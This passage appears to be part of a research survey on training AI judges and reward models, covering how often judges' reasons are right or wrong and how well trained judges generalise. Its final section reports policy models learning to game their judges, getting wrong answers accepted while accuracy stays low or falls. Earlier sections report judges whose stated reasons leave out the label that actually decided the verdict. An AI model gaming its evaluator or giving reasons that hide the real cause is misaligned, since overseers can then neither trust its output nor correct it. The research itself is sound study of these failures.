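| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.76% | 61.97% | 0.05% |
| Reasons about style only | 3.81% | 26.24% | 2.99% |
| Reasons that nobody could verify or refute | 2.31% | 21.17% | under 0.3% |

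HelpSteer3 has 4.37 expert reasons per comparison, so the scores mean that the judge recovered roughly 1.1 of them before training, 0.9 after training on verdicts alone, and 1.6 after training on both. The drop from 1.1 to 0.9 is modest, but with 1,000 comparisons it is probably not due to chance. The relative drop was larger on the creative writing test, at about 30 percent. That test has 207 comparisons from a different group of annotators, and the judges had not trained on its data.

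The kind of reason changed much more. Before training, nearly all the judge's reasons pointed to something specific in an answer. After training on verdicts alone, fewer than half did. About a third named a criterion without locating a problem, such as by saying that the code has a logical error, and about a fifth were generic or concerned style. Unsupported claims that one answer was more correct rose from about 1 percent to 12 percent of reasons.

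Verdict accuracy during training was nearly identical for the two versions, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the difference. An outcome-only reward does not penalize empty praise, and in this experiment the judge gave more of it as training went on.

Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean that the judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that strategically behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the judge has any such strategic intent.

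### Did the judge examine the answers less?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge stopped doing laborious checks and relied on easier cues that earned almost the same reward. For example, the judge has to count characters to find out that an advertisement is too long, but it can call the advertisement clear and engaging with almost no work. If they are right, the judge examined too little, which is the opposite of overthinking.

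Critique length would not reveal this. The test fixed the number of reasons at five, and five vague sentences can be as long as five specific ones. Critiques could even grow longer during training while the judge checks less. A length penalty wouldn't help either, since it penalizes an informative sentence as much as an empty one of the same length.

However, two features of the experiment leave room for other explanations. One is that the experts' lists contain only faults, so a judge can lose points by describing the winner's merits instead of the loser's faults. In a printed example, a user wants a list of moves for a video game character. The experts faulted answer B for misnaming the game's setting, inconsistent formatting and leaving out a section called "Unique Abilities". The judge trained on verdicts alone scored 0, although its critique, while weaker than the experts', made some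 relevant points. It praised A for including every required section, naming "Unique Abilities" among them, and pointed out two real spelling mistakes in B that weren't on the experts' list.

Some of the fall in rationale consistency may therefore reflect a switch from criticism to praise. The switch can't explain the rise in reasons that nobody could verify, or in reasons about style alone.

The judge may also write more than the listed reasons. Wang and colleagues' settings for their judges refer to a thinking process, and Qwen3 models can reason at length before they produce a formatted answer. If the judge reached its verdict in that earlier text, the verdict reward gave it little incentive to keep the list informative. It could have checked the answers carefully and still listed poor reasons. Scoring the earlier text for rationale consistency would show whether the checking itself was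 poor or only the list was.

### Counting right verdicts with wrong reasons

*R-Align* approaches the same problem with a pass-or-fail test. It defines spurious correctness as

spurious correctness = right verdicts with unsound reasons / all right verdicts

A grading model receives the judge's critique and a reference explanation of why one answer is better. It extracts from the reference the decisive differences between the answers, such as a factual error. It then checks whether the critique identifies them and passes or fails it accordingly. A critique that cites an answer's tone as the flaw fails if the reference cites a calculation error, even when both favour the same answer.

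The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with PPO, once rewarding only the verdict and once giving a reward of 1 only if both the verdict and the reasons passed. The table shows spurious correctness in percent, so lower is better.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| 8B, verdict reward only | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
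| 8B, verdict and reasons | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |
| 14B, before training | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| 14B, verdict reward only | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| 14B, verdict and reasons | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

At 14B, training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse on all three tests. On HelpSteer3, the share of correct verdicts rose from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but the share of comparisons with both a correct verdict and sound reasons fell from 44.5 to 40.1 percent. At 8B, the changes were small and went in both directions. Training on verdicts alone therefore doesn't always make the reasons worse, but two model sizes are too few to show what the effect depends on.

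Spurious correctness varies widely among released judges on the same test. On HelpSteer3, it was 59.0 percent for RRM-32B, 50.7 percent for the 32B RM-R1 that started from a DeepSeek-R1-distilled model, and 32.9 percent for the 32B RM-R1 that started from Qwen2.5-Instruct. Only the last was trained to imitate critiques by Claude and o3 before reinforcement learning. This training may have helped, as it seemed to with RM-R1's chat scores, but the starting models also differ.

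These figures depend heavily on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and graded the critiques against them. It was also one of the models ranked, and it had the lowest spurious correctness of all, 5.6 percent on HelpSteer3. Its references for HelpSteer3 have some independent basis because they summarise human experts' comments. For the other two tests, it was given only the label and had to justify it. If it found no important difference between the answers, it was told to explain how minor factors supported the label. Such a reference may itself be a rationalisation, especially where the label is doubtful.

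The researchers compared Gemini's grades with human grades on 53 critiques, all from one judge, Qwen3-14B, and found good agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90. They also argue that the decisive reasons must be fairly objective, because other strong models have low rates too. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5 with thinking scored 11.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking scored 12.5 percent. This argument is reasonable, since those models come from other companies, but strong models may share habits that human experts don't.

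### A third team, with a different grader

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares judges' critiques with those of HelpSteer3's human annotators. When a judge's verdict was right, its critique was still flawed 44 percent of the time for the 7B RM-R1 based on DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, where guessing seldom works, right answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning.

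Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of flawed reasons on HelpSteer3 was 12 percent in *R-Align*, less than half the rate in the other study. The two teams used different graders and standards, so readers can use the rates to rank judges within one study but not to establish how common flawed reasons are.

The researchers also compared the vocabulary of two judges trained on the same data with the same settings. The judge rewarded only for its verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, while the judge also rewarded for resembling human critiques used 4,436. The first judge used words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" more often, while the second used more words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated". The first judge's word choice matches the one-sided praise that Wang and colleagues found, although a smaller vocabulary alone wouldn't prove that its critiques were worse.

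### Multiplying the two rewards

Wang and colleagues reward the judge's reasons during training using average precision, a measure from search engines that favours putting the best items first. They go down the judge's list and, at each reason that matches one of the experts', calculate the share of reasons so far that match. They then add up these shares and divide by the number of experts' reasons.

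Suppose the experts gave four reasons. If the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match, it earns (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69. If the same three reasons come third, fourth and fifth, it earns (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36. The full reward is a product:

R = R_rationale × R_verdict

R_verdict is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A critique gets a reward only if it has the right verdict and at least one matching reason.

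| Judge | RM-Bench, verdict only / with reasons | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 83.6 / 86.7 | 70.0 / 79.1 | 76.8 / 82.9 |
| 30B | 84.9 / 87.1 | 75.7 / 82.0 | 80.3 / 84.6 |

Most of the gain in the average comes from JudgeBench, where the two judges got about 32 and 22 more of the 350 pairs right. Gaps this large would seldom arise from the choice of test pairs, but they could come from a lucky training run, since each recipe has only one score.

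The experiment doesn't show that better reasons caused the better verdicts. The second judge learned from richer data, because the experts' lists contain information that a bare label lacks. It also learned from more of that data, because the product is still higher for better critiques when every verdict in a GRPO group is right.

The reasons improved much less outside the training data. Rationale consistency rose by 0.12 on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.014 on creative writing, and with 207 comparisons that gain could be chance. The reward prevented the decline on creative writing but did not clearly improve the judge's consistency over its starting point.

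Average precision can also encourage overthinking, because adding a reason to the end of the list never lowers the reward and raises it if the reason happens to match. In the first example above, a lucky match in fifteenth place would add (4/15)/4, or about 0.07. Wang and colleagues limited the list to five reasons in testing but not in training, so the recipe gives judges an incentive to write long lists. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that a reward based on recall alone tended to encourage this sort of gaming, and uses F1 instead, which also takes into account the share of the judge's own points that match.

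### Why not reward the reasons alone, or add the rewards?

Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge only for its reasons, not for drawing the right conclusion from them. In 7.8 percent of cases, its verdict contradicted the reasons it had listed.

Adding the two rewards produced even more contradictions. The additive version is

R = λ · R_rationale + (1 − λ) · R_verdict

With λ = 0.8, the additive reward still gives 0.55 to a list of reasons worth 0.69 followed by the wrong verdict, and 0.2 to a right verdict with no matching reasons. The product gives both 0. The judge trained with the additive reward contradicted itself in 16.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.9 percent for the judge trained with the product. Wang and colleagues suggest that the additive judge learned to pursue each reward separately, but they don't explain why it did worse than the judge rewarded for reasons alone. The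 separate verdict reward may have taught it to pick the right answer even when its listed reasons supported the other one.

The additive judge was nonetheless slightly more accurate, averaging 85.5 percent against 84.6. The difference amounts to only four pairs on JudgeBench, but a developer who chose between the recipes by accuracy would have picked the judge whose reasons and verdicts disagreed about 18 times as often.

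### The cost of good reasons

Written explanations from experts are more expensive to collect than preference labels, which are fairly cheap. For the creative writing test, three annotators evaluated each of 350 comparisons, and Wang and colleagues kept only the 207 without disagreement. They note that a new language or subject would need similar work. They doubt that current models can replace the experts, since even the best models recover under 40 percent of the experts' reasons.

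Models are also unreliable at grading critiques without a human critique for comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested how well two models could grade them. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73 percent correctly on its own and 92 percent when it could compare the main points with a human critique. The cheaper GPT-5-mini judged 49 percent correctly on its own and 86 percent with the human critique.

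That team trained a separate model to predict the critique reward, using the HelpSteer3 comparisons that had human critiques, and then applied it to comparisons that had only labels. They kept updating this model as the judge's critiques changed. The judge earned 1 for a correct verdict plus a bonus for a good critique. For the 7B judge, the paper reports an average accuracy of 61.6 percent without the critique reward and 64.8 percent with it. But the seven benchmark scores behind the second figure average 63.4 percent, so the gain is 1.8 points rather than 3.2.

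Leaving out the bonus when human critiques were missing did worse than using no critique reward at all. The researchers blame the inconsistency between the two reward rules. Giving the bonus to critiques with wrong verdicts also lowered accuracy, which fits the argument for multiplying the rewards.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, go further by learning what a critique should cover. They use 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. One model writes a checklist of key points for each comparison, and another marks each point as matched (m), missing (u) or misstated (e) in the judge's critique. The critique's score is

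q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With two points matched, one missing and one misstated, q is 4/7, or 0.57. If the judge had left out the misstated point, q would be 4/6, or 0.67, so omitting a point gives a higher score than misstating it. The reward is 1 + λq for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

Li and colleagues also use the checklist when every verdict in a group is wrong. They show the judge which points one of its critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the label, and ask for a revision. If the revised verdict is right, it replaces the original, so GRPO has a correct verdict to learn from. They report gains over both earlier critique-based methods on seven benchmarks, with judges built on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B.

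However, the score covers only points on the checklist, so q wouldn't fall if a judge added irrelevant remarks or invented faults that the checklist doesn't mention. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier for proofs addresses that problem more directly by checking whether each reported fault exists.

When a comparison has a label but no expert reasons, the checklist writer gets a higher reward if its checklist gives higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts. This is a sensible substitute for expert reasons, but it brings back part of the original problem, because the writer could get that reward with a checklist that favours superficial features shared by the critiques with correct verdicts.

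### Reasons that leave out the real cause

None of these methods tests whether the stated reasons led to the verdict. A more direct test is to add an irrelevant cue, see whether it changes the verdict, and check whether the judge mentions it.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this in *The Silent Judge* with two prompted models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They gave each pair made-up labels for when the texts were written or who wrote them, then swapped the labels.

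| Judge and material | Labels on first / second text | First text chosen | After swapping the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions | 2025 / 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, questions | Expert / unknown source | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, stories | Human / language model | 78% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | Human / language model | 83% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 2025 / 1950 | 77% | 73% |

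In the first row, the labels must have changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts. Yet in every condition, both models' justifications cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label. Some of these remarks may have described the texts accurately, which would make them good reasons, but they were unfaithful wherever the label had decided the verdict.

A date can be relevant, since an answer from 1950 could well be outdated. But a judge that relied on the date for that reason should have mentioned it.

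The result doesn't transfer directly to trained reasoning judges. Marioriyad and colleagues had the models give the verdict first and a brief reason afterwards, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict. A judge that writes its critique first could weigh the label openly, but it may not. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models seldom revealed the hints that had influenced their answers, even though they wrote out their reasoning first.

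Unfaithfulness is easiest to see when the critique and the verdict conflict, as they did for the additive judge and for the maths models that worked out the right number and then chose option A. When they agree, researchers can detect it only by intervening. They could run the label test on a judge before and after verdict-only training, with the critique written first. They could also alter a critique partway through, for example by deleting the fault it relies on, and let the judge continue. If the verdict rarely changed, the stated fault probably didn't decide it, unless the judge had found the same fault again.

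## How do trained judges generalise compared with prompted reasoning models?

Reinforcement learning makes a judge much better at comparisons like those it trained on, and somewhat better at others. The trained judge can then beat a prompted reasoning model built on the same base, but it usually hasn't beaten a larger or newer one. Most of the evidence concerns judges released in 2025. No published test appears to compare a trained judge from late 2026 with the frontier models of the same period.

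### What a fair comparison needs

A trained judge might outscore a prompted reasoning model for reasons other than its training. It might have a larger or newer base model. Its training comparisons might share a source, or a human or model labeller, with the test. It might also use more computation by writing more before each verdict. A fair test would use the same base model for both, test data from a different source and labeller than the training data, and the same limit on how much each can write.

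No comparison so far seems to meet all of these conditions. Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with a reasoning model built on the same base model, mostly on unfamiliar data, although they used RewardBench scores to select their final model. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, tested trained judges on a benchmark that came out after the judges did, but the prompted models were built on different base models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a single base model but took their training and test comparisons from the same source. None of these teams reports matching how much text the models wrote.

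### Trained judges on a newer benchmark

IF-RewardBench tests whether a judge can tell how well an answer follows instructions, such as a word limit or a required tone. It has 842 instructions, each with about seven answers from the same model. People or scripts checked every answer against every requirement. One answer ranks above another if it meets all the requirements that the other meets and at least one more.

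The judge ranks the answers, and its score is a Kendall correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs of answers in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The last column of the table converts each score into the approximate share of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties.

| Judge | Type | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
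|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted | 0.513 | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | Prompted | 0.456 | 73% |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted | 0.178 | 59% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar reward model | 0.133 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted | 0.129 | 56% |
| RRM-32B | Trained reasoning judge | 0.072 | 54% |
| RM-R1-32B | Trained reasoning judge | 0.052 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted, no reasoning training | 0.048 | 52% |

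Both trained judges did only slightly better than guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that dedicated reward models generalise poorly. The scores fit that conclusion, but they don't show that judge training did any harm, because the benchmark doesn't include the 32B DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen that RRM-32B and this version of RM-R1 both started from. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger chat model of the same generation, did no better.

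QwQ-32B is a more useful comparison because it is a general reasoning model of the same size and generation as the two judges. It beat both without being trained specifically to judge, though it ordered only about 59 percent of pairs correctly.

The trained judges did worst when the requirements came from a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. RRM-32B's correlation fell from 0.144 for single requests to 0.004 for system prompts. Qwen3-32B's also fell, from 0.189 to 0.035, so the difficulty isn't specific to trained judges.

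Newer trained judges may do better, but their developers have tested them against old models. The judge described in *RightDiff* (2026) and STEP-GRM, introduced in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, both date from November 2026. Their developers compared them with prompted versions of GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Both papers argue that such models are prone to stylistic shortcuts because they follow no structured evaluation procedure. Even if that is true of GPT-4o, it may not be true of the models that developers would use as judges today.

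### The results from 2025

J1's results are the most detailed. Its 70B judge and DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B both started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The distilled model learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Distilled Llama-70B, prompted | J1-70B | DeepSeek-R1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 66.1 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.1 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
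| RM-Bench | 80.8 | 82.7 | 88.6 |
| RewardBench | 86.9 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| JudgeBench | 46.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 54.6 | 69.3 | 71.7 |

J1 beat the distilled model on every benchmark. It led by 14 points or more on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, but by less than 2 points on PPE and RM-Bench. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are small, and they count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, while the other benchmarks show each pair in one order.

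J1's large leads may therefore come mainly from steadier verdicts. Its developers trained it on every pair in both orders, while the distilled model had no such training. The distilled model's scores support this explanation, since it beat Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by 5.4 points on PPE Correctness but scored 2.6 points lower on JudgeBench. The 8B models show the same pattern. Reasoning training seems to have helped these models tell answers apart without making their verdicts consistent. Reporting the distilled models' accuracy in each order would show whether this is right.

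Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to select their model, which may also explain J1's 6.4-point lead on that benchmark. Selection alone probably wouldn't produce a gap that large, but it makes RewardBench the least reliable of the six comparisons.

RewardBench is also the only benchmark on which J1 beat DeepSeek-R1. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that J1 is better on tasks without checkable answers, because it scored higher on RewardBench's hard chat and safety pairs. The human votes in PPE Preference are evidence against this, since DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them more often than J1 did. With about 10,200 votes, the margin is hard to attribute to chance.

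J1's loss to a model almost ten times as large suggests that 22,000 training comparisons can't make up for the difference in size, though it doesn't show that J1 was trained badly. Generating more text doesn't seem to make up for it either. When J1 generated 32 critiques for each pair and the majority verdict was used, its PPE Correctness score rose only from 72.9 to 73.7.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested RM-R1 and the 14B and 32B distilled Qwen models it started from on 5,352 pairs of programs, repairs and software tests. It found that judge training brought no improvement over general reasoning models. RM-R1 had been trained on pairs of programs, but some of its training pairs contained artificially inserted bugs, while the benchmark's wrong answers came from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose errors are often subtle.

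Jiang and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B, a small general reasoning model, beat specially trained judges of up to 70B parameters. The 70B judges weren't reasoning models, so the result is better evidence for reasoning than against training judges by reinforcement learning.

### Narrow training data

JudgeLRM has the widest gap between familiar and unfamiliar tests. On PandaLM, the 7B judge roughly matched DeepSeek-R1, a model nearly a hundred times its size. Its F1 score was higher, 75.05 against 72.48, but it agreed with the human labels slightly less often, in 78.28 percent of comparisons against 78.67. With ties excluded, JudgeLRM was ahead on every measure.

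It did much worse when the developers of RM-R1 tested it on three other benchmarks:

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.1 | 64.3 |
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen2.5-Instruct | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |

GPT-4o is presumably far larger, so its lead over JudgeLRM could be due to size. RM-R1-7B is a fairer comparison. It started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the 7B JudgeLRM did, and it scored almost 10 points higher on average. (Chen and colleagues don't say which size of JudgeLRM they tested. If it was the 3B version, size would explain part of this gap too.)

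The most likely cause is the training data. JudgeLRM's comparisons all came from one collection, while RM-R1 was trained on a mixture of chat, safety, maths and code. The answers in JudgeLRM's data may also have been easy to tell apart. Chen and colleagues print an example in which one answer on American history repeats a sentence about the country's "tumultuous and tumultuous history", and the other lists dated events. Comparisons like this do little to train a judge to find one wrong step in a long solution.

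Other differences between the two recipes could matter. RM-R1 learned from example critiques and wrote rubrics. JudgeLRM scores each answer from 1 to 10, so it can produce ties, which may count as errors on benchmarks that require a winner. The published results lack scores for the untrained Qwen model on these three benchmarks, so it's unclear whether the training made the judge worse at unfamiliar comparisons or just failed to improve it.

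JudgeLRM learned from GPT-4's scores, but its agreement with PandaLM's human labels still rose by 14 points. The training transferred to new labellers on similar material, but it seems to have transferred much less well to new kinds of task.

J1 shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its 5,000 maths training comparisons came from the MATH dataset, and PPE Correctness includes a section built on that dataset. Training raised the 70B model's accuracy on the MATH section by 12.9 points, from 73.1 to 86.0 percent, but by only 4.7 to 6.9 points on the sections covering general knowledge, science, code and instruction-following. The 8B model, however, gained more on general knowledge (9.3 points) than on MATH (7.1).

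Gains from training can be very large when the test matches the training data. Raychev and colleagues trained judges to compare short stories, using labels from a 32B model that had learned from Reddit votes. The table shows how often different versions of the same 4B reasoning model agreed with those labels on pairs held out from training.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
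| Prompted, no judge training | 60.0% |
| Imitating critiques by Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| GRPO with a verdict reward | 83.2% |

A gain of 23 points is far larger than anything J1 achieved on PPE. The trained judge had learned one labeller's preferences, which a prompted model had no access to. Those preferences only approximate readers' preferences, since the 32B labeller agreed with the Reddit votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. J1's training barely raised the 70B model's agreement with PPE's human votes. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a judge a specific preference very well without necessarily improving its predictions of other people's preferences.

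### Reinforcement learning or supervised training?

A developer with labelled comparisons could skip reinforcement learning and teach the judge to output the right verdict directly. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, supervised | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
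| Example critiques only | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Example critiques, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Example critiques, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The full recipe beat supervised training on verdicts by 3.8 points on average. The lead was 7.1 points on RMB but only half a point on RewardBench, so RewardBench alone would have given a developer almost no reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

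However, much of that lead came from the example critiques. The judge trained only to imitate them already scored 72.0 on RMB. Further supervised training on verdicts lowered that score to 65.4, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly, to 73.0.

This fits the view that reinforcement learning preserves general skills better than supervised training does. But the supervised judge also stopped writing critiques in that second stage, which could explain the loss. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to continue supervised training on full critiques, which would require tens of thousands more critiques from a stronger model.

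JudgeLRM provides a second comparison, in which both methods use the same starting models and training data. The table shows the percentage agreement with the labels.

| Test | 3B: supervised / reinforcement learning | 7B: supervised / reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons from the training collection | 83.6 / 83.7 | 82.0 / 83.7 |
| PandaLM | 70.6 / 77.7 | 73.6 / 78.3 |

The two methods were close on familiar comparisons, but reinforcement learning did clearly better on PandaLM. F1 scores show the same pattern at 7B but not at 3B, where reinforcement learning's lead was larger on the training collection (9.6 points) than on PandaLM (6.0). Here too, the supervised judge gave its scores without reasoning first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

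Other experiments mostly had similar results. *Think-J* (2025) reports that training a judge's reasoning using the correctness of its verdicts as feedback worked better than other ways of fine-tuning the same model on the same data. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges trained with GRPO were more accurate on held-out story pairs than judges trained with supervision to give only a verdict, at every size from 0.6B to 14B. But the advantage can be small, as on RewardBench, where RRM-32B's average score was less than one point above DirectJudge's.

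### When does reasoning help a prompted judge?

Some models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, which lets researchers compare the same judge in both modes without training it to judge. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using small Qwen3 models on RewardBench and showing each pair of responses in both orders.

| Category | 1.7B: without / with reasoning | 4B: without / with reasoning | Computation at 4B |
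|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5 / 93.0 | 95.1 / 96.1 | 1.5 times |
| Chat Hard | 46.6 / 60.1 | 60.1 / 78.8 | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 71.6 / 71.7 | 84.2 / 87.7 | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning | 65.8 / 86.9 | 77.1 / 96.1 | 2.5 times |

The gains were largest for maths and code, and nearly as large for hard chat at 4B. Reasoning also made the 4B judge less sensitive to answer order. When the answers were swapped, its verdict stayed the same 91 percent of the time, up from 83 percent. This consistency improved most in maths and code and didn't change in easy chat.

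Results differed on safety, where a written rubric describing a good refusal raised the 4B judge's accuracy to 95.3 percent without reasoning, compared with 87.7 percent for reasoning without the rubric. The 1.7B judge also did better with the rubric, but the 0.6B judge did worse. Jayarao and colleagues didn't report results for combining reasoning with rubrics, which might work better than either alone.

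Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that telling a judge what to check can matter more than letting it reason. Qwen3-32B's correlation was 0.106 with neither reasoning nor a checklist of requirements. It was 0.129 with reasoning alone, 0.253 with a checklist alone, and 0.285 with both. Part of the checklist's gain may come from the change of task, because the judge with the checklist marked each requirement as met or not instead of comparing whole answers.

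In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues examined individual cases to explain why reasoning had helped their prompted judges so little outside maths and code. Reasoning helped when a judge had to verify something, was redundant when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge widened the evaluation to include irrelevant considerations. The harmful cases resemble overthinking, although these models had not been trained to judge. However, the cases are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how common this pattern is.

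Zhang and colleagues then built a router, a program that decides for each comparison whether the judge should reason. They report that it often matched or exceeded the accuracy of a judge that always reasoned, with much less computation. A router can be more accurate than constant reasoning only if the judge does better without reasoning in some recognisable cases, so this result is indirect evidence that reasoning sometimes makes verdicts worse.

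The benefit also seems to shrink as models grow. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained less from choosing between the two modes because they were already more accurate without reasoning. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of text and images, reports that reasoning clearly helps 8B models but has limited benefits for larger ones. It also reports that reasoning may amplify larger judges' biases.

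One large study, *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), seems to contradict the finding that reasoning helps most in maths. It tested small judges with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens. Of the 13 judges that could work under both limits, 8 were more accurate on maths with the 10-token limit, while 8 did better on commonsense and general questions when they reasoned.

The difference in maths probably arises because these judges were given the correct answer. They only had to check whether two answers matched, so reasoning could add little. It may even have made them less accurate. The short prompt told judges to look only at the final answer, and the labels depended only on that. A judge that read the working might reject a correct answer because of a faulty step, and that would count as an error in the study.

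It's harder to explain why reasoning helped elsewhere, since the judges had the correct answers there too. Laddha and colleagues cite the difficulty of commonsense questions. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71 to 95 percent. Some of this gain might come from matching an option's label to its wording, which can be hard to do in ten tokens.

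The most recent comparison, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026), tested ten much stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The judges marked 600 answers to very difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. Changing the reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy by about 0.1 points on average, and did not significantly change the share of errors that were wrong acceptances rather than wrong rejections. Prompt wording had a much larger effect on this share. Wrong acceptances made up 81 percent of errors with a minimal prompt, and 52 percent with a long prompt that included examples and a step-by-step procedure.

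This suggests that developers can save computation on such tasks, but the test had little room to detect a benefit from reasoning, because the judges were again given the correct answers and were right 96.5 percent of the time. For most questions, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the label from the judges' own majority verdict, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct. On the 47 questions where the judges disagreed most, changing the effort level reversed 13.5 percent of verdicts but changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. Effort mattered much more for o3-mini on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out the answer itself.

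## What happens when another model is trained on a reasoning judge's verdicts?

A policy trained on a reasoning judge's verdicts usually scores higher than the model it started from, sometimes including on tests with checkable answers. With enough training, though, it can learn to mislead the judge, and a written critique doesn't reliably prevent this. In the most thorough study so far, a judge's agreement with reference scores was a poor predictor of how well policies trained on its verdicts performed.

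### Why benchmark accuracy isn't enough

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers. When another model is trained on the judge's verdicts, its answers shift toward those the judge scores highest, whether or not they are good. If the judge overrates a kind of answer that is rare on the benchmark, the mistake barely affects its benchmark accuracy, but the trained model can learn to write that kind of answer almost every time.

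Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of this training with Qwen3-4B, which judged its own answers to school maths problems without seeing the solutions. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were right stayed at about 20 percent. The wrong answers became more convincing to the original judge, which, on a sample of 128 problems, accepted 65 percent of those from before training and 89 percent of those from after it. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without showing its reasoning. When policies reasoned step by step and were mostly right, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

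A critique helped only when it contained independent work. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers, compared with 1.2 percent when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. This remedy suits maths better than open-ended requests, such as those for dinner ideas, which have no single answer to commit to.

A judge's accuracy before training has some predictive value. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on maths problems against judges that answered only yes or no. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers later (rank correlation −0.69). Under a 1.5B judge, a 0.5B policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 9 percent, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68 to 100 percent.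 Under a 7B judge, the policy's accuracy stayed at 33 percent and acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 percent. But two judges that were about equally good at the start, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, accepted 76 and 86 percent of the same policy's wrong answers late in training.

### Policies trained on reasoning and non-reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) is the main study of using trained reasoning judges to train other models. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model from OpenAI, as a reference judge whose scores counted as correct. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7B to 14B parameters to reproduce those scores, using about 164,000 examples.

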